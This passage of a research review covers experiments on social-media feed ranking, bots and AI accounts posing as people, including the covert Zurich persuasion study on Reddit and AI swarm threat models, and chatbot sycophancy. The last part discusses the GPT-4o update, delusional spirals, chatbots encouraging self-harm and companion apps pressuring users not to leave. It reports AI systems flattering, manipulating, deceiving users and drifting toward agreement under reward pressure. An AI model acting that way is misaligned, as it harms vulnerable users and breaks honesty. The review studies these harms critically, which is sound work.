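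Milli and colleagues' audit is closer to a test. It drew on a theory by Brady and colleagues that people evolved to pay special attention to information that is prestigious, moral, emotional or about their own group, and that rankings exploit this. The extra anger in Twitter's ranked feed fits the theory. The preference for one's own political side fits less well, because people also showed it when they had time to think about each post. The ranking also showed people more of the angry posts that others had already written, without exaggerating the posts themselves.

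Hostile posts may not be especially engaging. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) found in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* that political posts on X got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. When they moved nearly all the hostile posts far down people's feeds, the time people spent on X didn't change significantly.

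For now, calling feeds a "supernormal stimulus" mostly restates that they are hard to put down. Habit, weak self-control and the lack of a stopping point explain more, and each has some experimental support. The idea could still be right about particular features, such as very high counts of likes, but each feature would need to be tested separately.

### Turning the ranking off and on

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. This changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation, as Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recount in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*. In other experiments on the two platforms, researchers removed reshared posts, showed people less from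 like-minded sources or took out political advertisements. They also found no effect on attitudes, according to Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*.

These results are good evidence that ranking doesn't keep people's opinions in place from day to day. But the participants already used the platforms, so ranking may have changed their opinions earlier, in a way that turning it off couldn't undo.

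Gauthier and colleagues could test this because X let people choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed, so the experiment turned the ranking on for some people and off for others.

| | Chronological throughout | Ranking turned on | Ranked throughout | Ranking turned off |
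|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy priorities shared with Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Don't view Ukraine's president positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

Turning the ranking on moved people towards conservative positions on all three measures. An index combining all the questions about policy and current events moved by 0.12 standard deviations, a small effect but unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.004). Turning the ranking off changed none of these opinions, and a small sample doesn't explain the lack of effect, because that comparison had about three times as many people. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party.

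A pattern in the table also suggests a lasting effect. After seven weeks, people who had just switched to the ranked feed gave much the same answers as people who had used it all along. This is only a hint, because the two groups differed to begin with. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older on average and more likely to have gone to college.

### How followed accounts explain the asymmetry

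Suppose Dana has always used the chronological feed. When the ranking is turned on, it shows her a political activist she has never heard of, and she follows him. If she later returns to the chronological feed, she will still see his posts, because that feed shows everyone she follows. Erik has used the ranked feed for years and followed several activists that way. Turning the ranking off removes the posts it recommends from strangers, but he still sees the activists he follows. An experiment that turns the ranking off for users like Erik will find little change in their views, even if the ranking once changed those views a good deal.

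Data from X support each step. A browser extension saved the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while the share of liberal posts was only about one point higher in the ranked feed. The ranked feed also had more posts from political activists and fewer from news organisations (11.3%, compared with 26.7%). People who had the ranking turned on were then more likely to follow conservative accounts (11.7%, compared with 8.0%). Their chronological feeds, which they weren't using at the time, came to contain about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Turning the ranking off had no significant effect on whom people followed.

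Nobody in the experiment had the ranking turned on and then off again, so Gauthier and colleagues couldn't observe whether new opinions last after the ranking is turned off. Opinions might persist for other reasons, for example because people rarely reconsider a view once they have formed it. People who choose a chronological feed may also want more control over what they read and may react differently to new content. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but acknowledge that they can't rule out differences in personality.

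New follows probably weren't the only cause of the original shift either. The share of people who followed a conservative account rose by only about four percentage points, while the answers in the table moved by five to seven points. The posts the ranking showed people directly must have mattered too, unless the few who followed new accounts changed their minds dramatically.

The shift came mostly from Republicans and independents, and Democrats' views hardly changed, although the sample was too small to be sure of this. The experiment measured people's opinions, not whether they had good reasons for them, so it doesn't show that the ranking misled anyone. On the functional accounts of manipulation, the problem with the feed is that it picks posts for the reactions they get.

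### Moving hostile posts up or down

Piccardi and colleagues changed only how much of one kind of content people saw, whereas turning a whole ranking on or off changes many things at once. In the summer of 2024, they had 1,256 Americans install a browser extension that reordered their X feeds as the feeds loaded. They used a language model to identify posts with at least four of eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working with opponents. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then spent a week either moving these posts far down people's feeds or adding more of them. The control groups kept their usual feeds.

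The next day, people rated how warmly they felt towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 points warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 points colder. Hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while scrolling, but these effects had gone by the final survey. Three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

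The two effects are oddly similar in size, given that one group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than its control group and the other saw only 23% more. If each post had the same effect, removing them should have had about four times the effect of adding them. The added posts agreed with the reader's politics, which may have made them more effective. But both estimates are very uncertain, and the true effect of removing hostile posts could be anywhere from almost nothing to about four points.

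Stray and colleagues ran a larger and longer test, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. From September 2024 to February 2025, they changed the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of volunteers on desktop computers. The 9,386 people in the final sample had either their usual feeds or one of five alternatives:

- Posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion or curiosity moved up.
- The same posts moved up, and insulting or outraged ones moved down.
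- Posts that defied political stereotypes replaced other political content.
- Posts that both Republicans and Democrats were likely to find valuable replaced other political content.
- News from credible and politically varied sources appeared among the usual posts.

On average, the alternatives reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. This included a 1.5-point fall in the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one. Part of that fall came from people feeling less warmly towards their own party. Each of the five alternatives was estimated to reduce polarisation, but only two had a significant effect on their own. One added news, and the other moved compassionate posts up and outraged ones down.

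An effect of only 1.5 points out of 100, on one of ten planned outcomes, wouldn't be convincing alone, but it is more believable because Piccardi and colleagues found something similar with a different method. Stray and colleagues compare the effect to reversing about two and a half years of rising polarisation in the United States, which makes it sound larger than it is.

Most of the other outcomes didn't change, including well-being and support for political violence. Adding news made people less hostile but not better informed. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly people who were shown the added news or the posts that defied stereotypes. Time spent fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by about 19 seconds on X. If hostile posts kept people on X, time spent there should have fallen too.

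These results are compatible with the null results from Meta. Switching to a chronological feed removes some hostile posts but adds others, whereas the two later experiments directly targeted the content most likely to affect how people feel about their opponents. They show that a feed's content can change those feelings, but not how much the platforms' own rankings have contributed to polarisation. On X, turning on the whole ranking had no measurable effect on polarisation.

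### What these experiments miss

The Meta experiments couldn't detect effects that happened before the experiments began, and neither can any other study that removes a ranked feed from people who are used to it. A cleaner design would assign new users to a ranked or chronological feed on the day they join, before they follow anyone. This would probably need a platform's cooperation, because outside researchers can't easily find people as they join.

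Experiments on a few thousand people also don't change the rest of the platform. If a newspaper learns that angry headlines do well and writes more of them, those headlines will appear in both chronological and ranked feeds, and comparing the two feeds will miss the change. Milli and colleagues raise this problem about both their own audit and the Meta results. Small experiments could also miss benefits. Stray and colleagues expect that a gentler ranking would have a larger effect if everyone had it than it did in their experiment, because writers would adapt to it and less polarised users would share less divisive posts. That is plausible, but their experiment can't test it.

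Overuse is also partly social. The 2026 brief by Allcott and colleagues cites research by Bursztyn and colleagues in which people benefited from using a platform once others were using it, but would have preferred that it didn't exist. A person who quits alone loses touch with friends who stay. An experiment that pays one person to cut down measures that loss along with any benefit, so it may understate what people would gain if their friends cut down too.

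The people who take part in these experiments are unusual. YouGov, the survey company that recruited for the X experiment, contacted 13,265 people and turned away 3,434 who weren't active users. About half of the rest finished the study. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, 17,095 people installed the extension, but the last survey got only 3,739 responses. Stray and colleagues found no sign that people dropped out of some groups more than others, which protects the comparison between groups but doesn't show how people who would never install such software would have reacted. For phone use, studying volunteers may understate the problem, since the estimate of overuse rose when Allcott and colleagues adjusted their sample to resemble the country.

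Much of the data is also old. The phone experiment dates from 2020, before short video had spread to most platforms. The X experiment ran in 2023, about a year before the platform's owner, Elon Musk, endorsed Trump. X can change its ranking at any time without telling anyone, so the conservative shift may now be larger, smaller or gone. The newest trials, with Danish and British teenagers, measured screen time and well-being but not political beliefs, and none of the experiments on belief included TikTok.

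## Studies of bots that pose as people

The experiments on feeds changed which posts people saw but did not distinguish posts written by people from those written by bots. Bots write some posts, though researchers disagree widely about how many bots there are. The best study of a covert campaign on social media found no detectable effect on people's opinions or votes, although that campaign relied mainly on people rather than software.

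### What a bot adds to a message

Bots can make one opinion look like many. Suppose a reader is undecided about a planned dam and thinks any stranger who comments on it has a 60% chance of being right. If five strangers independently oppose the dam, she should become 88% sure they are right, because each comment multiplies the odds by 1.5. If one operator runs all five accounts and would have opposed the dam whatever the facts, the comments give her no evidence and she should stay at 50%. Her reasoning is sound, but she is wrong about where the comments came from, like the simulated user who thought her chatbot was impartial.

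Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, use the term "synthetic consensus" for the false appearance of agreement that bots create by posing as many different people. They point out that crowds judge well only when their members judge independently. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants saw two Reddit conversations side by side, one written by people and one by a language model, with the same usernames and number of comments. The researchers concluded that models can generate realistic group discussions, but they didn't test whether a fake discussion changes its readers' opinions.

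Bots can also reply at any hour and post enough to hide what people are saying. If 20 people and 80 bots each post one comment on an article, a reader who looks at ten comments at random will see about two by people. The bots can crowd out people's comments without persuading her of anything.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a real case of fake accounts crowding out a genuine one. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement claimed that operators had created dozens of fake accounts resembling that of Hui Bo, a critic of the Chinese government, so that people searching for him would find the fakes. The user also claimed that filing thousands of complaints had got his real account restricted. When OpenAI's investigators looked at X in November 2025, the account was restricted and impostors appeared in the search results instead, but the investigators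 couldn't confirm that the complaints had caused the restriction.

Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, found that a bot could increase the variety of arguments even when people knew it was AI.

### Why estimates of prevalence differ

Researchers can detect bots by looking for accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent, or by scoring each account on how much it resembles known bots. Many studies of Twitter used a tool called Botometer to score accounts. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022) reports that an independent test of an early version found that it caught 92%, 99% and 94% of the bots in three collections of known spam accounts. The early version did worse on unfamiliar kinds of bot, a problem that a later version was meant to fix.

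Social bots are automated accounts that malicious actors use to sway opinion. In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) closely inspected hundreds of accounts that published studies had counted as social bots and found no social bots among them.

Both results can be right, because a tool that catches most bots can still wrongly flag many people. Suppose a tool catches 90% of bots but also flags 10% of people, and researchers run it on 10,000 accounts.

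| Real bots | Bots flagged | People flagged | Apparent share of bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 100 | 90 | 990 | 10.8% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 900 | 18% |

In the second row, 92% of the "bots" are people. Researchers can correct for this if they know the tool's error rates:

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

But when bots are rare, the correction is very sensitive to the tool's false alarm rate. If the tool flags 10.8% of accounts, a false alarm rate of 10% implies that 1% are bots, while a rate of 5% implies nearly 7%. Researchers seldom know the false alarm rate this precisely for a new group of accounts.

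Inspecting accounts by eye has the opposite weakness, since it can miss a bot that writes like a person. This is probably a bigger problem now than in 2022.

A study's answer also depends on whether it counts all automated accounts or all fake ones. The first count includes accounts that automatically post the weather and mislead nobody, while the second includes people paid to post under false names, who mislead others but aren't bots.

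People may also see bots where there are none, especially among their opponents. In October 2026, viral posts claimed that strikes on data centres of the Russian technology company Yandex had silenced Russian bots that supported right-wing movements in Germany, the United States and Britain. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* found no notable decline in activity. This doesn't rule out such bots, which could have been running elsewhere.

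### Whether exposure changes beliefs

Before the 2016 US election, staff of the Internet Research Agency, which was closely linked to the Russian government, ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans. People did much of the work, so this wasn't a pure test of bots, but readers saw the same false signs of local support that bots can create. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users before and during the campaign and compared their answers with the posts in their feeds.

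1% of these users accounted for 70% of the exposures to Russian posts. In the last month of the campaign, feeds averaged about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The typical user had no Russian posts in any given week. Strong Republicans, most of whom already favoured Donald Trump, had about nine times as many as Democrats or independents. The number of Russian accounts was also a poor measure of exposure, since 1% of them produced 89% of the Russian content in people's feeds.

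Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's views on eight policy issues, their sense of how far apart the candidates were, or their votes. They estimated that exposure changed support for Trump by −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78. The top of that range is about the size of his margin in Wisconsin. But about 21% of American adults used Twitter, so if they voted at the same rate as everyone else, a 0.78-point effect among them would have moved the national vote by about 0.16 points.

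The study was less able to rule out modest changes in opinion. For 17 of the 18 measures of policy views, ideology and perceived polarisation, it could exclude relationships larger than 0.2 standard deviations. Turning on X's ranked feed shifted political opinions by 0.12 standard deviations, so the study could have missed an effect of that size on some measures.

Exposure also wasn't random. People who were already moving towards Trump may have followed more partisan accounts and so seen more Russian posts. That would have made the posts look more persuasive than they were, so it can't easily explain why the study found no effect, although a bias in the other direction could have hidden one. The researchers knew which posts were in people's feeds but not which ones they read. They didn't study Facebook, and they couldn't measure how news of the campaign affected Americans' trust in the election.

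### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion there for others to argue against, and award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. The AI accounts posed as human users, including a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

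Such claims were common. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to label 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed an identity and 65% appealed to personal experience. They also stress that 93% of the comments expressed disagreement, far more than in earlier studies of human comments. That figure is less telling because the forum requires every direct reply to challenge the original post. The invented experience is more troubling because readers can look up a study that a stranger cites but can't check a story about the stranger's life. Jaidka and Ahmed didn't test whether these stories won more deltas.

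The researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), compared three versions of the AI with past human comments.

| Who wrote the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI that saw only the post | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI trained on comments that had earned deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
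| People | 3% | 2–3% |

These figures led to reports that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people, but the comparison is weak. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because they left out posts that were later deleted. If the three groups were about the same size, roughly 70 of the 478 comments earned a delta. If the AI earned none on the deleted posts, its overall success rate would fall from about 15% to under 7%. Digital Money Box's *Zurich Uni’s secret AI experiment manipulated Redditors’ opinions* gives totals of 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or 7.7%. That is still more than twice the human rate, though the two rates are based on slightly different ways of counting comments.

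The researchers also randomly assigned posts to the three versions of the AI, but they did not randomly assign whether AI or a person replied. The AI replied only to posts that it could answer without recent knowledge, while people replied to whatever they liked and may have put in little effort. The draft therefore supports the claim that personal details added little to the AI's success more strongly than the claim that AI argues better than people. The later contest between chatbots and elite debaters is much stronger evidence on the second claim.

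Deltas also tend to overstate persuasion, because someone can award one for a single point they had overlooked, and people who post on this forum have asked others to change their minds. Nobody checked what the people who awarded deltas believed a month later.

The draft reports that no user raised concerns that AI had written the comments. This suggests that the accounts blended in, but suspicious users could have ignored them.

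The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, about six weeks after the researchers told them about it. Reddit banned the accounts and said it was preparing legal demands, 404 Media reported (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The university told Research Live that the researchers had chosen not to publish "of their own accord" (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*). The Decoder reported that the project's leader received a formal warning, and that the researchers had falsely told their models that users had given informed consent (*Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*).

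The researchers withdrew the study because of these ethical objections, not because anyone had shown its figures to be wrong. But they never had to explain the missing posts to reviewers, so the figures deserve less trust than those of a published experiment.

### Warnings about AI swarms

Schroeder and colleagues warn that AI-controlled accounts could soon work together in "swarms". They define a swarm as a group of such accounts that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, and adapt to people's responses. A swarm also needs little human oversight and can work across platforms. The researchers make conditional forecasts that swarms will fake agreement between political camps, harass critics and gradually change how communities talk.

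*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which deals with Africa, distinguishes swarms from accounts that repost messages on a fixed schedule and from campaigns in which people use AI to run many false identities. The operations OpenAI reported in the past year seem mostly of this last kind, because people still planned them.

The Chinese effort that targeted Hui Bo was the largest by number of staff. The ChatGPT user reported hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. One update listed more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them got more than 300 shares or comments. OpenAI couldn't verify these figures, but the user had little reason to make the results look worse than they were. The operation may have done more harm through intimidation, since the user also claimed that some dissidents had posted less or given up.

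Another case in the same report suggests that an account's audience matters more than its use of AI. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian media network, generated seven tweets with one prompt, and six accounts on X posted six of them. The most popular tweet, posted by an account with more than 600,000 followers, got over 150,000 views. The least popular, posted by an account with 827 followers, got 57. There were only six tweets and they weren't identical, but the gap is too large for wording alone to explain.

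In one smaller Chinese operation, accounts posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising electricity prices. In another, accounts criticised American tariffs and technology policy to audiences in several countries. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) found that most posts from both operations got little or no engagement. CyberScoop points out that OpenAI isn't a neutral party, because it has raised money to build data centres. It also notes that OpenAI's report didn't claim that foreign accounts were behind Americans' opposition to data centres.

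In some influence operations, looking credible seems to have been more useful than simulating a crowd. In October 2026, OpenAI described a Russian group that ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently didn't know whom they were working for. OpenAI rated this operation highest for impact, and it was the first the company had disrupted at Category 5 on a six-point scale, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The group used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior. An Iranian operation placed almost 100 articles under false names, and OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* records that it also posted comments in bulk. Paganini's *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* (2026) describes another false think tank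 that relied on looking credible instead of on large numbers of bots.

Flooding may also be aimed at chatbots. Schroeder and colleagues cite the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. They infer that the network mainly targets the software that collects training data for language models. The copying is well documented, but its purpose and its effect on the models are less certain.

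None of these cases clearly meets the definition of a swarm, but the forecast is still plausible because the Zurich accounts took part in a forum for months with limited human help. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of influence campaigns, but says whether these campaigns change public opinion remains an open question.

### Unknown operators and unmeasured readers

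Outside observers can establish that a group of accounts posted the same material, and sometimes that the accounts' identities were false. A false identity is enough to show deception, because an account that falsely claims to belong to an American mother deceives its readers no matter who runs it. Showing who was responsible is much harder. OpenAI had the prompts behind the tariff campaign but still couldn't tell which institution the campaign's operators belonged to.

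The known cases are also a biased sample. Clumsy operations are probably easier to catch, so their low engagement doesn't show that undiscovered ones fail too. OpenAI sees only the operators who use its models, and the Chinese user's reports mention other models that ran on the operators' own computers. But observers can also overestimate an operation's success if its accounts share and comment on one another's posts.

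View counts also don't measure what readers came to believe. To find out, researchers would need to compare people's opinions before and after they saw the posts with those of similar people who didn't see them. A platform that discovered a bot network could hide its posts from a random half of users for a week before removing them for everyone, and survey both groups. But the platform would knowingly leave the other half exposed, and after the reaction to the Zurich experiment, few platforms are likely to try this.

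## Records of chatbots in ordinary use

Most chatbots are openly presented as chatbots, and some people talk to them for months. Most experiments with flattering chatbots lasted only minutes. Incident reports, chat logs and medical records cover much longer periods but rarely include a comparison group.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

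When a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, it replied, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. OpenAI acknowledged that, besides praising users excessively, the model had fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much reliance on short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin" and was more impressed that OpenAI had published anything. On 2 May, OpenAI published a longer account of the training. Besides the new reward for thumbs-up ratings, the update changed how ChatGPT used its memory of each user and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal,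 which had been holding sycophancy in check.

A small change in weighting can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores a correction one point above an agreeing answer, while users rate the agreeing answer two points above the correction. If user ratings make up 20% of the total, the correction scores 0.4 points higher overall. If they make up 40%, the agreeing answer scores 0.2 points higher, and training starts to encourage agreement. OpenAI didn't give the real weights.

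None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and the expert testers who had doubts were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI also tried the model on a small number of users, but it judged the trial partly by their thumbs-up ratings, which the training had just rewarded, so good results were likely whether or not the model had become sycophantic.

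OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's personality block a launch. It also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which could discourage flattery only if people tire of it.

OpenAI made several changes at once, so the incident doesn't establish which one increased sycophancy. The company also didn't publish a measure of the increase.

### Attachment to GPT-4o, and later models

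Many users were fond of GPT-4o even without the faulty update. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, they protested, and the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days.

Some attachments were extreme. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines chats, mostly with GPT-4o, from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm. Some of them devised rituals and coded messages to preserve "their" chatbot between sessions, and many feared that its developer would erase it. These people are not typical users, and most of those who protested may simply have preferred the older model's style.

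GPT-5 was also sycophantic in these logs, but they included too few of its conversations to compare the two models. In a study in *JAMA Psychiatry*, psychiatrists tested several versions of ChatGPT with 79 statements that someone with psychosis might make and 79 ordinary ones. The Washington Times (2026) reported that every version often responded inappropriately and that the free one was the most likely to affirm disturbed thinking. Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear trend in sycophancy since 2024, but they tested models on ordinary decisions. Supporting an investment someone already leans towards is very different from confirming a delusion, so a model could improve on one test and not the other.

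### What 1.5 million conversations contained

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published a much larger study of ordinary use, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). The study used language models to classify about 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025 by whether they could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements with Claude's, or lead the user to act against their own values.

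A transcript seldom reveals what someone values, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for these harms, on a scale from none to severe. They also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written. The ratings in the last column come from a separate collection of more than 500,000 conversations that users marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

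| What the conversation could distort | Example of severe potential | Conversations with signs of actual harm | Users' ratings where there were such signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a supposed government plot | 0.048% | Above average |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance | None detected | Below average |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 0.018% | Below average |

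About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs, according to Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The other two kinds of severe potential were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000.

About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms, compared with under 1% of those on software development. Software development made up about 40% of use, so the overall average is a poor measure of the risk to someone asking for advice about a partner.

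In the conversations that could distort beliefs, Claude endorsed users' existing suspicions more often than it invented facts, which it rarely did. Its endorsements included words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In one group of conversations, users treated technical glitches and social media activity as proof that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were conspiring against them. They asked Claude for its opinion, took its agreement as more proof and expanded the theory. This resembles the simulated delusional spirals, except that real users often asked for the validation.

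### How users rated these conversations

Users gave better-than-average ratings to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms. When there were signs of actual harm, the ratings seem to have depended on whether the user had noticed it. People who had sent Claude's words to a partner or relative often regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me", and these conversations got low ratings. People who had adopted a false belief mostly went on believing it, and their conversations got high ratings. Training a model on these ratings would therefore discourage harms that users regret, but not false beliefs that they never discover.

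The ratings apply to whole conversations, though, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful chatbot. Anthropic's reward model was less biased than the ratings suggest. On 360 invented prompts designed to elicit such replies from Claude, picking the reply the reward model scored highest, out of up to 32, did not make harmful replies much more or less common.

Among the rated conversations, the share with potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June. Claude may have become worse, or more vulnerable people may have started using it or rating it. People may also have had fewer ordinary mistakes to complain about as the models improved, which would raise the share even if nothing else had changed.

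### The limits of classification by a model

Claude Opus 4.5 did most of the classifying, and over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. However, a confusion between "moderate" and "severe" counted as agreement by this measure. Small error rates also matter more when the problem is rare, as in bot detection. If the classifier wrongly labelled one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, these errors would account for about two-thirds of the reported rate for distorted beliefs.

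One known mistake is that the classifier, when used to find users who treated Claude as their master, also flagged users who made Claude call *them* master. Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual harm are probably too low, because people seldom return to a chatbot to report that its advice went wrong. That seems likely, but false alarms would raise the figures.

These are also rates per conversation, not per person. Someone who starts five conversations a day has about 1,800 a year, and one or two of those would be severe cases if such cases were spread evenly. If a few people account for most of them, nearly everyone else would have none. The rates are not rates of delusion, because the severe category also includes replies in which Claude gave the user fabricated information.

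### Inside the logs of delusional spirals

Moore and colleagues studied far fewer users but followed them for much longer. Their 19 logs contain 391,562 messages, and some users exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few months. About half the logs included pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half included discussions of whether the chatbot was sentient. A language model labelled the messages, and its labels matched the researchers' in 78% of a sample.

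The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages, but this count includes messages that only summarised what the user had said, as a good listener might. More worryingly, 37.5% of their messages described the user or their ideas as having grand significance. One chatbot told a user that an idea was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". In 21% of messages, the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient.

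The chatbots handled crises inconsistently. After the 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal thoughts or thoughts of self-harm, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help 56% of the time, but encouraged or assisted it 10% of the time. After the 82 messages about violence towards others, it encouraged the violent thoughts in a third of cases and discouraged violence in only a sixth. (The paper also gives 17% as the rate of encouragement, apparently by confusing it with the rate of discouragement.)

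Conversations continued more than twice as long after the user or chatbot expressed romantic interest as they did after other messages at a similar point. The researchers can't tell from the logs whether affection keeps people talking or people already absorbed in a conversation become affectionate. The logs include no heavy users who stayed well, and the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion, so many people who never become deluded may get grandiose praise just as often.

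### Companion apps that discourage goodbyes

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or partners, and their makers market them as a remedy for loneliness, according to the campaign group Public Citizen. Research cited by Moore and colleagues found that such apps emotionally manipulate users who try to end a conversation.

If a user says goodnight and the chatbot replies that it will be miserable without her, the reply makes leaving feel unkind without giving her any reason to think that staying would be good for her. Accounts that treat manipulation as a kind of pressure fit this case well, though they fit autoplay poorly. An audit of such replies can show that an app uses the tactic, but not whether a designer wrote it in or the chatbot learned it from training on engagement. Measuring how much longer the tactic makes people stay would require an experiment that varied the reply to a goodbye.

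### People who came forward

The Human Line Project is a support group for people harmed by their conversations with chatbots. Etienne Brisson founded it in March 2025 while a relative was in hospital. In the first week of his search for similar cases, he received ten responses, six of which described hospitalisations or deaths, The Logic reported. The group has since helped 357 people, according to a later report in The Logic. The stories it has collected come from 22 countries and include 15 suicides, 90 hospitalisations and six arrests, according to Guardian figures quoted by Irish Tech News.

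Allan Brooks, who helped found the support group, came to believe that he and ChatGPT had made a mathematical breakthrough. When he realised they hadn't, he demanded an explanation. He recalls in The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* that the chatbot told him it was built to keep users engaged at all costs. Its answer isn't good evidence about its design, because a chatbot can't inspect the decisions its developers made, and a sycophantic one may well agree with an angry user's accusation.

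In another well-known case, Eugene Torres came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. He appeared in the *New York Times* article that prompted Georgetown Law's brief on sycophancy.

The support group, the press and the researchers have largely drawn on the same people. The Human Line Project, the support group, referred 12 of the 19 people in the study by Moore and colleagues, and journalists referred others. The study's logs therefore mostly add detail about cases that were already known.

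### Lawsuits

In November 2025, seven plaintiffs sued OpenAI in California, claiming that ChatGPT had caused delusions and mental health crises. By 2026 at least 13 such suits were part of a single proceeding there, according to the newsletter AI Human Story. Brooks is also suing. *ChatGPT Allegedly Told a Man Experiencing Delusions That He Was Jesus* (Prada, September 2026) reports another suit, by a Californian who says that ChatGPT reinforced his religious delusions during a manic episode before he attempted suicide.

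Meetali Jain, the lawyer who filed the first wrongful-death suits against makers of generative AI, estimates that about 250 people have contacted her organisation, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026). Their complaints range from lost sleep to delusions and suicide.

Lawsuits could reveal a lot, because courts can order companies to hand over complete logs and internal messages. But a complaint gives only one side's account, and the plaintiff's lawyers are likely to quote the most damaging exchanges. A verdict or settlement would resolve a claim of liability without showing how often chatbots cause psychosis.

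### Why cases cannot give a rate

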